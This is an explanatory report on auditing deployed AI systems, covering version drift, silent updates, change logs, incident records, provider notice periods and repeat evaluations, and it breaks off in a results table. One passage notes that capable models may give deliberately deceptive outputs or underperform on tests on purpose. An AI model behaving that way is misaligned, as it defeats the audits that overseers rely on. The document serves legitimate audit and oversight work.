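# Incident records and post-deployment change logs as evidence for AI safety audits

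## What incident records and change logs are, and why auditors use them

People rely on the results of an AI safety audit after the date on which the system was tested. For example, a team might test a system in March and report in April, and a hospital might read the report in September and decide to use the system. The hospital is then assuming that the system still behaves as it did in March, which the tests alone cannot show. Some laws depend on the same assumption. Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required employers who use AI tools in hiring to have an outside party check those tools for bias, and the result, as Facchini (2026) notes in *Auditing a Moving Target*, serves as regulatory evidence for up to a year.

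Commercial language models rarely stay the same, which makes it less safe to infer their current behaviour from an earlier audit. Customers reach a model through a chat page or an API (a channel through which other software sends requests), but the model runs on the provider's own computers, and the provider can change it between requests. In September 2025 Facchini audited four such models for bias in judging start-up founders. A year later the providers had retired two of them, a hosting company had withdrawn a third from the access route used for the audit, and the fourth, still available under its old name, gave a measurably different pattern of answers. A reader could not have learned of these changes from the 2025 results.

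Auditors therefore need evidence about what happened after the test. They can test again, and they can read other people's incident records, which describe what went wrong in use, and change logs, which describe what the provider changed.

### The terms

In this report, an *audit* is an evidence-based assessment, by a party other than the system's builders, of whether a safety claim holds or a system meets a standard. Its *evaluation window* is the period between the first and last observations used to support the finding. This window can be very short. Facchini's first round of 21,600 queries was run entirely on 14 September 2025, so a finding from that round has a one-day window, no matter how long people cite it.

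An *incident record* is a dated account of a harmful or unintended event involving an AI system. The company, a regulator or an outside party may keep it. A user's dated complaint also counts. In November 2025 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, disclosed that a state-sponsored group had used its model in a cyberattack campaign, with AI doing 80 to 90 per cent of the work. Three months earlier, the company had described attacks in which humans remained "very much in the loop directing operations". In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) use the two disclosures to show how much a threat can change within a single annual audit plan.

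A *change log* is a provider's dated list of changes to a deployed system. For example, OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) lists a typical update on 24 June to chat-latest, a name that points to whichever Instant model ChatGPT currently uses. OpenAI updated chat-latest again on 7 October, and by then described it as the latest model available to several tiers of ChatGPT subscriber.

The name chat-latest is an *alias*, a model name that the provider redirects to newer versions over time. A *snapshot* is one fixed version of a model, with an identifier that should never point to anything else, such as gpt-4.1-2025-04-14. Providers do not always use these terms consistently. OpenAI refers to "the chat-latest snapshot" in its entries, so an auditor has to check whether a name always points to the same version rather than rely on the provider's label.

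*Drift* is a change over time in what a deployed system does under the same name. Facchini calls it *version drift* if the provider serves the same model differently, and *product drift* if the provider has replaced or withdrawn the model behind the name. For example, Google's changelog recorded on 8 October 2026 that requests for gemini-3.7-flash now went to gemini-3.8-flash.

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) define a *silent update* as a change that affects behaviour and that the provider has not publicly tied to a named version and date. Google's redirect was not silent in this sense, because Google logged it. It was still easy to miss, since nothing in the model's replies indicated it.

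### The layers of a deployed system

A provider can cause drift without changing what most people think of as the model. Abraham and Bucknall divide a deployed system into three layers and observe that current governance obligations apply mainly to the innermost layer.

At the centre are the *weights*, the numbers that a model acquires in training and that determine how it responds. A provider changes them by training the model further, by distilling it into a smaller one, or by quantising it, which means storing the numbers at lower precision. Under an alias, customers need not notice. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, kept the name deepseek-chat in service from May 2024 while the model behind it passed through ten documented releases in nineteen months. A request that one release refused, the next might answer. (Quantisation fits the division of drift badly. Abraham and Bucknall count it as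 a change to the model, but the name arguably still stands for the same model, which would make the result version drift.)

The *system layer* is everything besides the weights that shapes the model's behaviour, such as the system prompt (standing instructions the model receives along with the user's words), safety filters, routing between models, tools and reasoning settings. On 1 July 2026 Anthropic put its model Fable 5 back into service with a new safety filter and unchanged weights. Any refusal measurements an auditor had made in early June therefore described Fable 5 with the old filter. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) discuss such changes as "configuration drift" and warn that even modest ones can matter, such as enabling a new tool, relaxing a filter's threshold, or changing the routing for some users or at some times of day. Routing by time of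 day is a particular problem for auditors because a test run overnight could measure a configuration that daytime users never encounter.

The outermost layer is the *product surface*, the chat page, app or API through which people reach the system. A chatbot can switch models mid-session, so that a long conversation begins with the model the auditor tested and ends with one the auditor has never seen. This could matter a good deal for a claim about, say, how the system treats a user in distress over many turns. An update may also change the surface and the answers together. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describe an update to GPT-5.5 Instant on 28 May that changed its response style and removed canvas, a workspace for writing and coding, while keeping the same model name. The company's stated aim was more readable answers, but an auditor who had tested the model's coding through canvas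 had tested a surface that the updated model no longer offered.

### What each kind of evidence can contribute

Suppose an auditor measured how often Fable 5 refused dangerous requests in the first week of June 2026. Anthropic's note of 1 July gives the auditor a reason to doubt that figure and the date from which to doubt it, but the auditor has to run the same test again to get a new figure. Incident records start from what happened to actual users, so they can reveal kinds of harm that nobody thought to test for and that neither the note nor the repeated test would show.

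A change log shows when to expect drift, a repeated test measures it, and an incident record can reveal what the test missed. Each source has a weakness that the auditor cannot correct using that source alone.

A change log records what the provider chooses to enter. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers for their Silent Updates Scorecard and found that eight published release notes or change logs, but only two flagged safety-relevant changes in them. Providers covered launches and prices much better than changes in the behaviour of existing models. Facchini read the public documents of six firms and found that the firms date product drift but generally not version drift, although the Fable 5 note is an exception. OpenAI discloses that it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year and that this can alter the output of an unchanged model, but it does not say when. A gap in a change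 log is therefore weak evidence that nothing changed.

An incident record exists only if somebody notices the harm and writes it down, so a system with no recorded incidents may be safe, or its failures may have gone unreported. One well-documented case establishes that a system can behave in a certain way. It doesn't show how often the system does so, because the record rarely includes the many uses in which nothing went wrong. The record also may not identify the snapshot or the filter in use at the time.

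Repeating a test comes closest to observing drift directly, but it does not show the cause. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) summarises a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, and found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed. They had used an API name that the provider can point at updated versions. The scores alone cannot show whether the provider replaced the model or reconfigured it, but a dated log entry might.

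A repeated test also detects changes only in what it measures. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers in June and August under a pinned identifier. The model's tendency to favour whichever option came first roughly halved, while its bias when the verb in a question was flipped stayed the same to three decimal places. Over the same period, the model began refusing two veterinary questions. An auditor who had repeated only the verb test would have reported a stable system and missed the change in what the model refused.

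Even a test and a change log together may not establish why a model's behavior changed. Facchini sent gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 identical prompts a year apart, and the advantage the model gave to founders from elite universities shrank by about a fifth. OpenAI's documents describe a way this could have happened, but none of them records that it did, so Facchini offers version drift as an interpretation and does not claim it was the cause.

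### Frontier AI auditing and access to records

Much of this uncertainty comes from working outside the developer, and Brundage and colleagues propose giving auditors more access. In *frontier AI auditing*, as they define it, third parties use "deep, secure access to non-public information" to verify a frontier developer's safety and security claims and to evaluate its systems and practices against relevant standards. "Frontier" covers general-purpose systems no more than a year behind the state of the art.

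The definition needs its second half because verification alone would favour companies that claim very little. A developer that says only that it thought about safety before release could easily pass. The definition is also narrower than the general sense of audit given above, which an outsider could satisfy using only public documents.

Brundage and colleagues give four reasons for wanting non-public information. A developer may run its most dangerous systems only inside the company, or offer versions with fewer guardrails to selected customers, and tests of the public product will not cover either. Developers may also publish less about risks and safeguards to avoid helping criminals and hostile states; they already withhold details of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. As systems increasingly combine several interacting models, the final output reveals less about how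 it was produced and what might fail. More capable systems may also produce intentionally deceptive outputs or perform badly in tests on purpose.

Incident records are especially important when a system is used internally, because an event may leave no public trace if no outsider can reach the system. Even when auditors have access, their findings can go out of date. Brundage and colleagues expect some conclusions to become misleading within days or weeks, so they recommend new reviews after major releases and serious incidents. Their scheme grades the confidence an audit warrants on four AI Assurance Levels, and includes information on previous incidents starting at the second.

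How an auditor can use such information depends on its kind. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025) sorted the evidence into four classes in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*. Gomez and colleagues adapted the classes to internal audit, the function within a company that checks its controls and reports to the board. Brundage and colleagues do not consider internal audit independent enough to provide credible assurance on its own, but an outside auditor can use the classes equally well.

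| Class of evidence | Examples in Gomez and colleagues | What an auditor can assess with it |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | Organisation charts, board minutes, policies | How the company intends to govern safety |
| Procedural | Internal procedures, system documentation, change-management pathways | Whether the design of the controls is adequate |
| Operational | Interviews, walkthroughs, incident records | Whether the controls work in practice |
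| Technical | Model weights, evaluation results, system logs | How the model and its automated controls behave |

Incident records thus belong to the operational class. Without material of this class, Gomez and colleagues argue, an audit can confirm that a policy exists and makes sense but cannot verify that it works. They point to the Boeing 737 MAX, where operational audits revealed a systematic failure to follow documented procedures. Companies are wary of sharing this material because it can expose weak controls and failed escalations. Gomez and colleagues rate its sensitivity as medium to high.

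Homewood and colleagues classify internal incident reports as procedural evidence with low confidentiality, and the emails, message threads and escalated tickets around an anomaly as operational evidence with high confidentiality. A finished report is somebody's account of the event, written afterwards, while the messages come from the event itself. An auditor who asks for "incident records" and receives only finished reports has the tidier but probably less informative part of the evidence.

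Changes to a system leave similar records. A published change log is presumably structural evidence, like a company's other public outputs. The approval emails and request tickets behind a change are procedural evidence. The system logs, which record events and changes of state in order, are technical evidence and highly confidential. The published log lists only the changes the company announced, so an auditor needs the tickets and system logs to find out which changes it made.

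## Establishing which version was tested and which was served

Outside auditors rarely see a company's tickets or system logs, but they can keep a thorough record of their own tests. They have to do this while the tests run, because some of the information cannot be recovered later.

In September 2025, Facchini's software did not store the model name that each provider's API returned with its answers. A year later, Facchini used the code that had sent the requests and the providers' bills to work out which models had answered. For three of the four models, the number of input tokens (the chunks of text by which providers charge) on the bills matched the study's records to within a few per cent. OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough to check the fourth, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, so the code is the only evidence that this model answered in that round. It was also the only model still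 available for a retest, so the study's most direct comparison over time has the weakest record of which model answered at the start.

### What to record with every test call

| Item to record | What it settles later |
|---|---|
| Requested identifier | Whether the auditor asked for a snapshot or an alias |
| Returned model string, and any fingerprint | Whether the provider reported another model or configuration |
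| Date and time of the call | Which change-log entries came before the call and which came after |
| Access route (API, chat page or hosting company) | Which filters and retirement dates applied |
| System prompt, or a note that there was none | Whether a repeat uses the same standing instructions |
| Sampling and reasoning settings, including defaults | Whether a repeat allows the same randomness and the same amount of reasoning |
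| Full prompt text and its hash | Whether a repeat uses the same words |
| Raw response, errors and retries | Whether the auditor's own software affected the result |

Model names are easy to misread. For example, claude-sonnet-4-5 is an alias for the snapshot claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929. The name claude-sonnet-4-6 has the same format but is itself a snapshot, according to Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning*, because the company dropped dates from its identifiers with the 4.6 generation. The log should therefore note which snapshot each name referred to on the day of the test.

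The returned model string is the provider's own report of which model answered. If it differs from the requested name, the request was redirected, but a match does not rule out a change in how the model answers. Facchini logged both names for every call in both 2026 rounds and they always agreed, yet the answers of one model, Claude Fable 5.1, changed measurably within five weeks. Some APIs also return a fingerprint, a code for the configuration that handled the request, which is easy to save.

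Auditors need to record settings more carefully than they used to, because models no longer accept the same ones. Facchini set the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, to 0.7 wherever the provider allowed it. Claude Fable 5.1 did not accept a temperature setting, and Gemini 3.7 Flash had no option to switch off its default reasoning. In July 2026 Google deprecated temperature and two related settings in its API, so an auditor can't count on being able to set them next year. Default values belong in the record too. OpenAI has said that it will continue to adjust the thinking-time settings in ChatGPT as models evolve, so a note reading "Standard" doesn't show how long the model reasoned.

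Identical settings do not guarantee the same system. Abraham and Bucknall distinguish deterministic controls from reproducible replay. Setting the temperature to zero or fixing the random seed reduces the variation between answers from one snapshot, but it does not keep that snapshot in service.

The time of each call can reveal a problem within a single test run. In one of Facchini's runs on Claude in October 2026, the first five repetitions took 48 minutes and the remaining twenty took 18 minutes. Facchini treats these as two serving regimes. The run would have looked uniform if the log had recorded only the date.

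A *hash* is a short string that a program computes from a file, and changing even one character of the file produces a different string. Facchini's prompt files from September 2025 and September 2026 have the same hash, so the prompts cannot explain any difference between the two sets of answers. These files held the finished prompts, as the models received them. The project's repository also contains a second version of the 2025 prompt, which limited investments to between 10,000 and 1,000,000 euros. Facchini could show from the finished prompts that no round had used this version, which the templates alone could not have established.

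### Saving the provider's documents on the same day

Along with the test log, the auditor needs copies of the provider's change log, deprecation page (which lists the models it will retire), terms of service, usage policy, and system card (the developer's report on a model's tests and safeguards). These documents show what the provider was promising at the time, which the test log does not. The copies should date from the day of the test, because providers overwrite these pages when they update them.

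In an earlier copy of *Deprecations*, OpenAI promised at least six months' notice before it retired a generally available model and at least three months for specialised variants. By November 2026 it had added image generation models to the three-month class, but the page doesn't give the date of that change. The retirement notices on the page are consistent with it, since users of gpt-image-1.5 got about six months in June and users of gpt-image-2 got three months in November. An auditor who had planned around six months would need a saved copy of the page to prove what the policy used to be.

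Part of this work can be automated. OpenAI's API returns a list of models with an optional shutdown date for each, and a script can save that list whenever a test runs. But Abraham and Bucknall found a machine-readable feed for change logs at only two of the nine providers they examined.

Their evidence files are a reasonable model for an auditor's archive. Each entry holds a web address, an access date and the exact passage. Where a current page was not enough, they used Internet Archive copies from twelve, six, three and one months before the scoring date. Auditors who forgot to save a page can try the same, though the Archive may not hold a copy from the day they need. It also makes sense to save everything again on the day the audit report is finished and compare the two sets, since any difference falls within the period for which the auditor is answerable.

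### The Silent Updates Scorecard

Abraham and Bucknall wanted to know how much of this an outsider could do using public information. Their Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, covers nine companies that offer their own models through an API: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. It also covers seven hosts, which run models built by other developers: AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI, Google Vertex AI, Together AI, Groq, Fireworks AI and Replicate.

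The researchers answered 29 questions about each of the nine providers, in seven groups: versioning, change logs, differences between the chat page and the API, retirement policy, the link between safety evaluations and served versions, reproducibility, and support for outside monitoring. Four further questions applied only to the hosts. The researchers fixed the questions and scoring rules before starting.

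One rater collected more than 270 pieces of evidence from public documents and ordinary API access, and did all the scoring. A co-author then checked whether the evidence justified each score and whether similar evidence had received similar scores. This check would catch careless scoring, but it is weaker than having a second person score everything from scratch, and there is no figure for how often two raters would agree.

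The average provider earned 16.4 of 37 possible points. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8, although Meta's API was in preview or behind a waiting list for parts of the study, which left less to inspect. An auditor can't do much with these totals because they add points for a long notice period to points for a seed setting, so the separate counts are more useful.

| What an outsider could find | Providers |
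|---|---|
| Model identifiers with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Numerical safety results | 7 of 9 |
| Safety comparisons between successive versions | 6 of 9 |
| Documentation of an identifier that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| Terms of service that permit benchmarking | 3 of 9 |
| A public map from aliases to snapshots | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names a pinned snapshot | 1 of 9 |
| A way to check that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |
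| A content policy tied to a particular version | 0 of 9 |

Every provider puts versions or dates in its model names, but such a name is useful to an auditor only if the evaluation uses the same name and somebody can check what runs behind it. Most providers' evaluations don't use the same name, and no provider lets anyone check what runs behind its model names.

The zeros are probably the most reliable numbers in the table, because Abraham and Bucknall searched documentation, archived pages, software references and system card appendices for a counterexample to each one. A zero still means only that they found no public counterexample. The company may keep a perfect internal record of which snapshot it evaluated.

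Seven providers publish numerical safety results, and six document substantial re-evaluation when they make a major release, which suggests that a lack of testing does not explain why providers publish no link. Abraham and Bucknall conclude that the missing piece is "binding", their term for a public mechanism that attaches a result to one particular deployed system.

### The chain of custody, link by link

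In an AI audit, the *chain of custody* is a checkable link from the system an evaluation describes to the system users get. In a criminal trial, it is the record of everyone who has held a piece of evidence, which lets the court check that the exhibit is the object the police collected. Abraham and Bucknall count a chain as established only if the evaluation includes a unique identifier, the API still offers that identifier, and the published method is detailed enough for an outsider to repeat the evaluation. They found no complete chain at any of the nine providers.

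The paper's example is OpenAI's GPT-5, one of the best documented systems in its sample. OpenAI published a forty-page system card with safety scores by category for several variants. An auditor who wants to rely on those scores has to find the same system in the API.

The GPT-5 system card calls the evaluated systems gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, which are names for deployments that change over time. The API offers dated snapshots such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, but the card does not specify which snapshot produced the scores, so an auditor can't show that they came from the model being served.

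Even if OpenAI had named the snapshot and the API returned that name on request, the auditor would have only OpenAI's word for which version was served. No public information lets an outsider confirm that the weights, system prompt and filters behind the name match those in the evaluation. The auditor also cannot tell which revision of OpenAI's usage policies applied to the evaluated system, because the policies cover the whole service rather than particular versions.

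The auditor could instead repeat OpenAI's safety tests on the dated snapshot and compare the scores. Matching scores would be some evidence that the systems are the same, though two different models can also score alike. OpenAI's terms restrict benchmarking for competing systems, which may deter the auditor. On 11 June 2026 OpenAI also announced that it would shut down the snapshot, gpt-5-2025-08-07, on 11 December. After that date the standard API will refuse requests for it, although OpenAI may sell some customers dedicated capacity to keep using a retired model.

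Outsiders know even less about the chat page than about the API. Seven of the nine providers run a chatbot as well as an API, and Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the seven discloses which dated snapshot its chatbot uses. The chatbot and the API can also offer different models. OpenAI removed GPT-4.1 from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but left it in the API (OpenAI, 2026). Anyone who audited GPT-4.1 through the API that summer was testing a model that ChatGPT users could no longer choose.

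Anthropic comes closest to documenting the full link between the version tested and the version served. It names pinned snapshots, and it says in the system card for Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. Abraham and Bucknall give it only partial credit because some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores across several internal snapshots, including variants with the safeguards removed. There are good reasons to report a worst case this way, but an auditor would be wrong to cite such a figure as a measurement of the public model.

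### Names that outlast their models

If the evaluated system is identified only by an alias, even a careful log may not show the auditor which model was tested. DeepSeek kept the names deepseek-chat and deepseek-coder for backward compatibility when it upgraded both to a new model, DeepSeek V2.5. That was one of deepseek-chat's ten documented releases. A result that a report attributes to "deepseek-chat, 2025" could belong to any of several models. But DeepSeek listed the releases in its public notes, so an auditor who recorded the date of each call can place the result between two of them.

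Google's change log takes more work to interpret. On 21 January 2026, Google pointed the alias gemini-pro-latest to gemini-3-pro-preview. On 9 March, it shut down gemini-3-pro-preview and redirected that name to gemini-3.1-pro-preview. An auditor who called the alias in February and again in April would need both entries to see that the model had probably changed, but the March entry doesn't mention the alias.

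The same name can also stand for different systems at different companies. Abraham and Bucknall found four kinds of divergence between developers and hosts:

- Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, while AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.
- Cohere retired command-r-03-2024 in September 2025. Bedrock's date for the same model was August 2026, and neither company published a notice to reconcile the two.
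- Azure OpenAI applies a content filter by default that OpenAI's own API does not have, so the same GPT-5 deployment can refuse different requests.
- Together AI serves OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b at a stated numerical precision, and Groq serves the same weights at a precision it doesn't disclose.

For a safety audit, the filter is the most serious of these. A refusal rate measured through Azure may be a poor guide to the rate on OpenAI's own API, even on the same day and under the same model name, so the log should include the access route.

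The model host Replicate identifies each deployment by a *content hash*, a hash of the packaged model, and keeps older versions available under their hashes. An auditor can record the hash during a test and check months later that the version offered is bit-for-bit identical. Abraham and Bucknall found nothing equivalent at any other company in their sample. They take Replicate's system as proof that binding is technically feasible and that its absence elsewhere is a choice.

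That conclusion seems right, within limits. A developer could publish a hash without revealing its weights, because nobody can reconstruct a file from its hash. But someone with inside access would have to confirm that the hash matches what the developer runs, and a hash of the weights alone would not cover a filter or a system prompt outside the package. The developer of a large commercial service that changes its filters often would need to hash the whole configuration, which no company in the sample does publicly.

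### Terms of service that restrict testing

Outsiders might make up for missing documentation by testing more, but the terms of service may prevent this. Abraham and Bucknall judged that six of the nine providers restrict benchmarking. Cohere's terms explicitly forbid using the service "for any other benchmarking or competitive purposes". The other five (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI) have clauses against building competing products, which a provider could plausibly interpret as covering benchmarking. Among the hosts, Together AI bans benchmarking outright.

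The count of six therefore includes one clear prohibition and five clauses that need interpretation. The one available example of enforcement is from July 2025, when Anthropic revoked OpenAI's access to Claude under its competing-product clause. Press reports named benchmarking among the concerns. OpenAI is a direct competitor, so the case is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat a university or an audit firm. Facchini later sent 248,400 requests to models from five developers, using ordinary paid accounts under the published terms, and published the results. Four of those developers are on the list of six.

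Auditors still face a risk, since a provider can close an account halfway through a test. A good record on documentation guarantees little here. Cohere earned 62.9 per cent of the points available to it on the scorecard, a slightly higher share than OpenAI, yet it has the most explicit ban. The obvious precaution is to get written permission before testing and keep it with the saved terms.

Abraham and Bucknall would prefer a legal safe harbour for good-faith benchmarking in the public interest. They suggest eligibility could depend on a transparent method, notice to the provider and non-commercial intent. Requiring non-commercial intent might exclude many of the people this report is about, because companies usually pay for their audits.

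### What providers promise about future changes

An auditor who knows which version was tested still needs to know how long it will stay in service. On 29 October 2026, Facchini collected the public documentation, policies and terms of OpenAI, Google, Mistral, Anthropic, DeepSeek and Together AI, through which the study had accessed DeepSeek's model. The analysis covers 43 passages, each assigned one of seven codes, such as a notice period, a change in how the provider serves the same model, or a different model under the same name.

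Facchini was the only coder, with help from a language model, and checked each code against its source. As with the scorecard, nobody measured whether a second coder would agree. Facchini coded only explicit statements and published the full list, so readers can check any passage that looks doubtful.

The stated notice periods for generally available models run from none at all to six months.

| Company | Stated minimum notice | What happened to models in the study |
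|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 6 months | gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 got 3 months |
| Mistral | 6 months | mistral-large-2411 got 3 months |
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Fable 5.1 is in service until at least September 2027 |
| Together AI | 2 to 3 weeks, or 3 days for a redirect | DeepSeek-V3.1 left the access route on 14 May 2026; only the removal date is on record |
| Google | None for stable models | gemini-2.0-flash got three and a half months |

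In the two cases where Facchini could compare the notice promised with the notice given, the provider gave half of what it had promised. Mistral announced on 27 February 2026 that it would retire mistral-large-2411, and did so on 31 May. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 on 14 January 2027. OpenAI's policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but the company gave no reason.

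Two cases are too few to conclude that notice periods are uninformative. OpenAI's current list includes full six-month notices for GPT-5, o3 and GPT-5.1, and three-month notices for GPT-4o and two smaller models, issued on the same day as the one for GPT-4.1. An auditor can treat the stated period as a reasonable estimate of how much warning to expect. Even when the provider keeps to it, the period is short compared with how long people rely on audits. None of the five periods covers the year for which a bias audit counts as evidence under New York City's law.

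The contracts offer less than the documentation. Facchini found no contract that guarantees a stable model or advance notice of changes to a particular model. All of them reserve the provider's right to change or discontinue the service. Google may discontinue any API at any time without liability. OpenAI's customers may terminate if the company materially reduces functionality, but this doesn't let them keep the model. Anthropic's 60-day notice period is in its documentation, not its commercial terms, so the company could shorten it by editing the documentation.

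When the notice period ends, requests to a retired Claude model return an error, according to Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, though cloud platforms that offer the same model may set other dates. No one can mistake that error for an answer from the old model. Anthropic has also committed to preserving the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, so someone might be able to retest a retired version with the company's cooperation. A faithful repeat would also need the filters and settings used at the time, which the commitment doesn't mention.

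On 8 October 2026, Google redirected gemini-3.7-flash to gemini-3.8-flash. A redirect like this is worse for the auditor than an error, because software that uses the old name keeps working. Google had released gemini-3.7-flash only on 13 August, with an introductory price due to last until the end of December, and the change log contains no earlier warning of the redirect. Facchini had tested the model on 14 September, so the result described the model served under that name for another 24 days.

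The two models perform very differently on some tasks. In Google's *Developer's guide to Gemini 3.8 Flash*, the newer model scores 90.8 per cent on Terminal-bench 2.1, a test of command-line tasks, and the older one scores 81.6. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult academic questions, they score almost the same, with 45.4 for the newer model and 45.7 for the older. An auditor who used academic questions to check for the redirect could well have missed it.

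### Dated replacements and undated serving changes

Google's redirect was abrupt, but it has a recorded date, as do the other retirements and withdrawals that Facchini examined. With that date and a log of call times, an auditor can tell whether each result came before or after the change.

Changes in how a provider serves an unchanged model are much harder to trace. Four of the six companies offer pinned names, and only Anthropic promises without restriction that the model behind the name will stay the same. That promise covers the weights for each identifier, but Anthropic may still change the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around them. A safety auditor is likely to care about the classifiers at least as much as the weights, because the classifiers determine which requests the model can answer.

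Facchini's collection has only one dated example of such a change, the return of Claude Fable 5 with its new filter on 1 July 2026. Anthropic had released the model on 9 June and suspended it on 12 June, after researchers reported a weakness in its safeguards and the US government imposed export controls. In *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic warned that the filter would flag harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging. It added that blocked requests would go to Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, and that users would see a notice when this happened.

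A test of Fable 5's coding after 1 July could therefore include answers from Opus 4.8. An auditor who ignored the notices would attribute those answers to Fable 5 and would probably underrate it. An auditor who discarded those answers would measure Fable 5 more accurately, but not what customers get when they request it. Either choice can be defensible if the log records which model gave each answer.

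The Fable 5 case had a public date partly because a government order had taken the model away from every user, and Anthropic had to explain its return. Providers face no such pressure when they make an ordinary adjustment to a filter. They probably also have a commercial reason to announce retirements more readily than filter changes, because a retirement breaks customers' software unless the provider warns them, while most customers won't notice a filter change.

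OpenAI's undated disclosure that it reconfigures its infrastructure a few times a year is more typical. Anthropic tells customers that if a model behaves unexpectedly under a stable identifier, an infrastructure update is the most likely cause. Customers therefore have to infer the update from the behaviour, whereas an auditor would want a record of the update to explain the behaviour. Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring providers to log changes to filters, routing and system prompts within a fixed period. Until providers do so, an auditor can ask the provider for the dates of any serving changes during the evaluation window and note whether it answers. If it doesn't, the only way to date such a change from outside is to run the same test repeatedly and see when the results change.

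## Repeating an evaluation to measure drift

Two runs of the same test rarely give exactly the same result, because language models generate text partly at random. If an auditor repeats a test after a year and the score is different, the system may have changed or the difference may be due to chance. To tell these apart, the auditor needs to know the test's *noise floor*, which is how much the score varies when the system hasn't changed.

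### How to design the repeat

A repeat test has four steps:

1. Run the test and keep a full log, including the scoring rules.
2. Run it again after a short interval, when the system has probably not changed. The difference between the two runs gives a first estimate of the noise floor.
3. Run it again after the longer interval that the audit is about, such as a year.
4. Compare the long-term change with the noise floor, using a statistical test chosen before anyone has seen the results.

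An evaluation can be repeated without waiting for a fixed date. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends keeping a fixed set of test items and rerunning them whenever the provider, model version, numerical precision or decoding settings change.

Like the prompts, the scoring has to stay the same. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) scored one fixed set of answers to maths problems in two ways. Changing only the rule for extracting the final answer raised the model's measured accuracy from 23 to 57 per cent.

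Repeated evaluations are harder to control when another language model does the grading, since the grader can drift too. In *Who Drifted*, Li (2026) has the grader regularly re-score a fixed set of human-labelled items. The items and labels never change, so only a change in the grader can shift its scores on them. When Li switched from one version of a Gemini grader to another, the method identified the grader as the cause in all 60 runs. An auditor with only two rounds to compare can more simply keep the raw answers from the first round and have one grader score both rounds together.

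Safety test results can vary surprisingly widely even when the model has not changed. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open models running on fixed software, so no provider could have changed them. An AI grader labelled each answer as a refusal, a partial answer or full compliance. Across five random seeds, between 5 and 12 per cent of prompts received different labels at temperature zero, and between 13 and 24 per cent did at the highest temperature. Some of this variation came from inconsistent grading.

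A single prompt that a model refused in March and answered in September is weak evidence of drift. The overall refusal rate is usually steadier, because changes in opposite directions partly cancel out.

Scores may also vary with the time of day and the day of the week. For *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave a fixed GPT-4o snapshot the same physics problem ten times every three hours for almost three months. They found no overall trend, but daily and weekly rhythms accounted for about a fifth of the variance in the scores and moved them by up to 14 per cent of the scale. The researchers suspect that providers use less computation per request when their servers are busy, but they did not test this, and one physics problem may not be typical of other tasks.

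An auditor who tested on a Tuesday morning and again on a Sunday night could mistake such a rhythm for drift. It makes sense to spread the calls over several hours and weekdays, on the same schedule each time. Differences between models can also be short-lived. In *GardenBench* (2026), a daily test of many models, GPT-5.6 Sol beat GPT-5.5 on 17 August and lost to it on 23 and 26 August.

The auditor should choose the statistical test and the number of checks beforehand. A large set of results allows many comparisons, and some will look striking by chance. Repeated checks carry the same risk. Li simulated the common practice of running a standard significance test after every new observation, and the test raised a false alarm in 75 per cent of the streams in which nothing had changed.

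### Facchini's simulated investor

Facchini's study is a large example of this design. It is a fairness audit, but a safety auditor also needs to know whether a later measurement differs from an earlier one by more than chance would produce. A safety auditor would vary the requests instead of the founders and record refusals instead of investments.

Each prompt contained a short pitch for a language-learning tool and instructions to act as a venture capitalist and decide whether to invest and how much. Only the founder's name, the matching pronouns and the university varied. The 36 names covered two genders and six origins, and each appeared with an elite and a non-elite university in each of three countries. Each run made 25 calls for each of the 216 resulting profiles, or 5,400 calls.

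Facchini ran the test in September 2025, in September 2026 and five weeks later in October 2026. The three rounds totaled 248,400 calls, most of them in October, when six models judged six different pitches. The October repeat came after the year-long interval, so it measures how steady the models were in autumn 2026. They may have been more or less steady in 2025.

The results are *effect sizes*, measured here as Cohen's d, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation. The standard deviation measures how widely the individual amounts spread. In September 2025, gpt-4.1-2025-04-14 gave founders from elite universities 16,950 euros more on average. The standard deviation was about 36,000 euros, so the effect size was 0.47. A year later, the gap was 12,966 euros and the effect size was 0.37.

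Effect sizes let an auditor compare results on different scales, but they can mislead. Between Mistral's old model and its successor, the elite effect rose from 0.23 to 0.51 although the gap fell from 24,084 to 19,691 euros. The successor's amounts were much less spread out, so a smaller gap produced a larger effect size. An auditor should report both the effect size and the gap in euros.

### What changed in GPT-4.1 after a year

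Facchini compared nine effects for gpt-4.1-2025-04-14, the only model still available for a retest. The effects of origin are relative to White American founders, and those of university country are relative to the United States.

| Effect on the amount | Sept 2025 | Sept 2026 | Oct 2026 | Corrected p for the one-year change, by call | Corrected p, by name |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elite university | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.38 | 0.029 | 0.585 |
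| Female founder | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.357 | 1.000 |
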